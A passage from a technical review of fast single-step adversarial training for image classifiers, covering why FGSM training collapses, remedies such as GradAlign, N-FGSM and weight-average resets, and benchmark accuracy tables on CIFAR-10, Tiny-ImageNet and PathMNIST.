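The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the three-pixel example, the gradient is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1). If the gradient at a nearby random point is (0.4, −0.3, 0.1), the cosine of the angle between the two is 0.97 and the penalty is 0.03λ. If it is (0.2, 0.5, 0.1), the cosine is 0.03 and the penalty is 0.97λ. The penalty depends only on the gradients' directions, so a network can't reduce it just by having smaller gradients.

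With GradAlign, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 did not collapse at perturbation limits up to 16 grey levels, or in additional runs at 24 and 32. It also ran for 200 epochs without collapsing. The collapse did not occur when GradAlign prevented the loss of alignment, which is good evidence that the loss of alignment is part of the cause.

GradAlign slows training because lowering its penalty requires differentiating a gradient. Training takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM, which removes much of the speed advantage over PGD. In Pan and Yao's tests on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes, GradAlign took about 10 hours and PGD training took about 8.

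### More noise and no clipping

A cheaper remedy came from de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*. Their method, N-FGSM, treats the noise as a change to the training image and not as part of the attack:

noisy image = x + a random amount between −2ε and +2ε for every pixel value

training image = noisy image + ε · sign(input gradient at the noisy image)

N-FGSM doesn't clip the perturbed image to within ε of the original. With ε set to 8 grey levels, a pixel value can therefore change by up to 24, and the typical change is about 12 if the noise and the step are unrelated. These perturbations are larger than those of plain FGSM, yet N-FGSM avoided collapse on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN at perturbation sizes where the random start failed. Its robust accuracy matched or exceeded GradAlign's with a third of the computation.

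This is evidence against perturbation length as the general explanation for collapse. Length may still explain why the random start of 2020 worked, because a plain step of the same length did equally well. But a long perturbation doesn't cause a collapse if enough of it is noise. de Jorge and colleagues found that lengthening the gradient step without noise led to 0% accuracy under PGD. With noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68%, while a step of 1.5ε gave 0%. They also found that the loss around images stayed smooth after N-FGSM training, much as it does with GradAlign, so strong noise may keep the gradients aligned without an explicit penalty.

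On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 6 grey levels, models trained with N-FGSM had 17.12% accuracy under PGD, compared with 16.49% for FGSM with a random start and 0.08% for plain FGSM. Training with two-step PGD also collapsed at larger limits.

### Recovering from a collapse

Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) argued in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* that even successful runs can collapse. They tested a random-start run every 10 batches instead of once per epoch and found that its robust accuracy fell suddenly but recovered within a few batches, and the run ended well. They argued that the random start matters because it sometimes lets the attack find a useful direction again after the gradient has become misleading.

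Li and colleagues checked this by removing the random start and adding another way for the network to recover. Every 20 batches, they measured accuracy under PGD on some held-out images. If accuracy had dropped sharply, they trained on PGD examples for a few batches, then returned to plain FGSM. The network collapsed repeatedly but recovered each time and finished robust, so a random start is not necessary if something else can restore the network. Putting the random start back still helped, making collapses much rarer.

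Recovery also makes longer training possible. None of the 25 ordinary random-start runs got past epoch 70 without a lasting collapse. With PGD as a rescue, a ResNet-18 reached 48.43% on CIFAR-10 in 28 minutes, compared with 46.14% in 12 minutes for the usual short run. Using this method for the first 70 epochs and PGD for at most ten more gave 53.09% in 41 minutes, compared with 51.74% in 166 minutes for PGD training throughout. This suggests that multi-step attacks matter mostly near the end of training.

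Pan's remedy restores the network without any PGD training. Many training programs keep a running average of the weights:

new average = 0.9995 · old average + 0.0005 · current weights

After a 75-batch collapse, the weights from those batches make up less than 4% of the average. In Pan's experiment, the current weights' accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% between two checkpoints, while the averaged weights' accuracy stayed between 44% and 46%. Moving from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training does little to bring them back.

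The fix is to replace the weights with their average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan combined this with a training loss that penalises differences between the network's scores for a clean image and its attacked version. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none of four did with them. One run ended at 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack with the 8-point threshold but at 7.94% with a 10-point threshold, where the reset came one epoch later, after the average had already deteriorated. Resets don't work for plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts too.

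Other researchers look for the cause in the training examples. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that shortly before a collapse, the attack step starts to lower the loss on a few images instead of raising it. Its method, AAER, penalises such cases. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network responds to a planted trigger and ignores the rest of the picture. Both accounts are consistent with a network that recognises the single-step perturbation. Neither rules out explanations based on drifting weights or misaligned gradients, which may describe the same event differently.

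### The best recent methods

In their benchmark, Pan and Yao trained the same networks with every method, for the same number of epochs and without extra images. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8 grey levels for some of the methods, along with Pan's later result under the same rules.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
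| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 94 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% | 44 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 49 |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% | 63 |
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% | 116 |
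| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 |

FGSM-PGI starts each step from a perturbation based on gradients from earlier in training. LIET, from 2025, removes label information during training, which is related to the label leaking found in 2016. NuAT penalises differences between the scores for clean and attacked images across a whole batch.

Plain FGSM training scores well above zero because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against PGD attacks on held-out images, and that version normally comes from before the collapse. The single-step methods use weight averaging, so the fair comparison is PGD training with averaged weights. On CIFAR-10, LIET scores half a point lower than this baseline and Pan's method matches it, at about half the training time. On the other two datasets, Pan's method scores slightly higher.

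Part of the gap between single-step and multi-step training is now in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, models trained using PGD with averaged weights classified 82.36% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 80.98% for NuAT, 80.68% for LIET and 78.59% for N-FGSM.

Pan's results also rest on few runs. Four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. Pan also had to choose new penalty strengths for each image collection. In one run of the underlying method, accuracy stayed high on the held-out images while the network failed on the test images, so the reset rule would have missed the collapse.

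All these figures are far below the 73.71% reached by the strongest published CIFAR-10 network, because the benchmark uses small networks and bans generated training images. Its results therefore can't show whether single-step training would do as well as PGD training for larger networks trained with generated images.

Methods that work on the standard datasets don't always work on others. Teymourian and colleagues trained networks on PathMNIST, a dataset of tissue images, using each method's published settings. Under AutoAttack at 8 grey levels, N-FGSM had 1.90% accuracy and AAER 1.89%, compared with 35.54% for their own method, SORA. N-FGSM did much better with half the usual step size, reaching 37.08% under 10-step PGD, but the same setting reduced its PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%. If a method needs several trial runs for every new dataset, much of the time it saves is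 lost.

### Choosing the size of the training perturbation

Researchers usually train at the same perturbation limit they test at. Training at a larger limit can add robustness, but it makes a collapse more likely and lowers clean accuracy. de Jorge and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at 12 grey levels and tested them at 8. Compared with training at 8, accuracy under PGD fell from 46.08% to zero with the random start. With GradAlign it rose from 48.14% to 50.6%, but clean accuracy fell by more than three times as much, from 81.9% to 73.29%.

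A smaller training step can be the better choice if the full step causes a collapse, as the plain step of 7 grey levels showed. But the network is then never trained on perturbations near the edge of the test limit. Li and colleagues instead changed the size during training. They got better results with single steps of 4 grey levels followed by PGD at 8 than with 8 throughout.

Even a method that doesn't collapse loses clean accuracy as the perturbation limit grows. Teymourian and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at four limits and evaluated each against 10-step PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack.

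| Limit, in grey levels | N-FGSM, clean | N-FGSM, PGD | SORA, clean | SORA, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.40% | 66.44% | 87.85% | 66.86% |
| 8 | 79.05% | 48.73% | 79.90% | 48.64% |
| 12 | 69.36% | 37.54% | 72.18% | 37.32% |
| 16 | 61.20% | 29.23% | 67.66% | 27.12% |

When the perturbation limit rose from 4 to 16 grey levels, clean accuracy fell by 26 points for N-FGSM and 20 for SORA. MultiGrad, which combines gradients from several random points, had 36.65% accuracy under PGD at 12 grey levels but zero at 16, so a method that works at one limit can fail at a larger one. De Jorge and colleagues found that the gap between single-step methods and 10-step PGD training also widens as the limit grows.

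Drawing the size at random, as in the ImageNet training of 2016, is an alternative to fixing it. SORA draws a separate size for every pixel value, between zero and a maximum that depends on how straight the loss is:

largest step = the smaller of 2ε and 0.02 / (1 − v)

Here v is the slope of the loss at the end of the step divided by its slope at the start, averaged over recent batches. If the slope has halved, v is 0.5 and the largest step is 0.04, or about 10 grey levels. If the slope has dropped to zero, the largest step is about 5 grey levels. On CIFAR-10, the loss stayed close enough to linear for SORA to use the maximum of 2ε for almost all of training, which makes the average step equal to ε. On PathMNIST, it kept adjusting the largest step. The adjustment adds almost no computation because both slopes come from gradients that training already computes.

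Teymourian and colleagues argue that randomly varying the perturbation size prevents epsilon overfitting, but their PathMNIST results better support adjusting the maximum size. Accuracy under PGD was 45.56% with the full method, 45.35% without the random sizes and 17.23% without adjusting the maximum.

The safe perturbation size for training also depends on how much of the network is trained. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that FGSM training of a ResNet-50 from scratch on Caltech256 collapsed at 8 grey levels. Adapting a pretrained network by training only its bias terms, or only small added layers, remained stable up to 12. At 16, training the added layers collapsed. Training the bias terms did not, but it fell well behind PGD.
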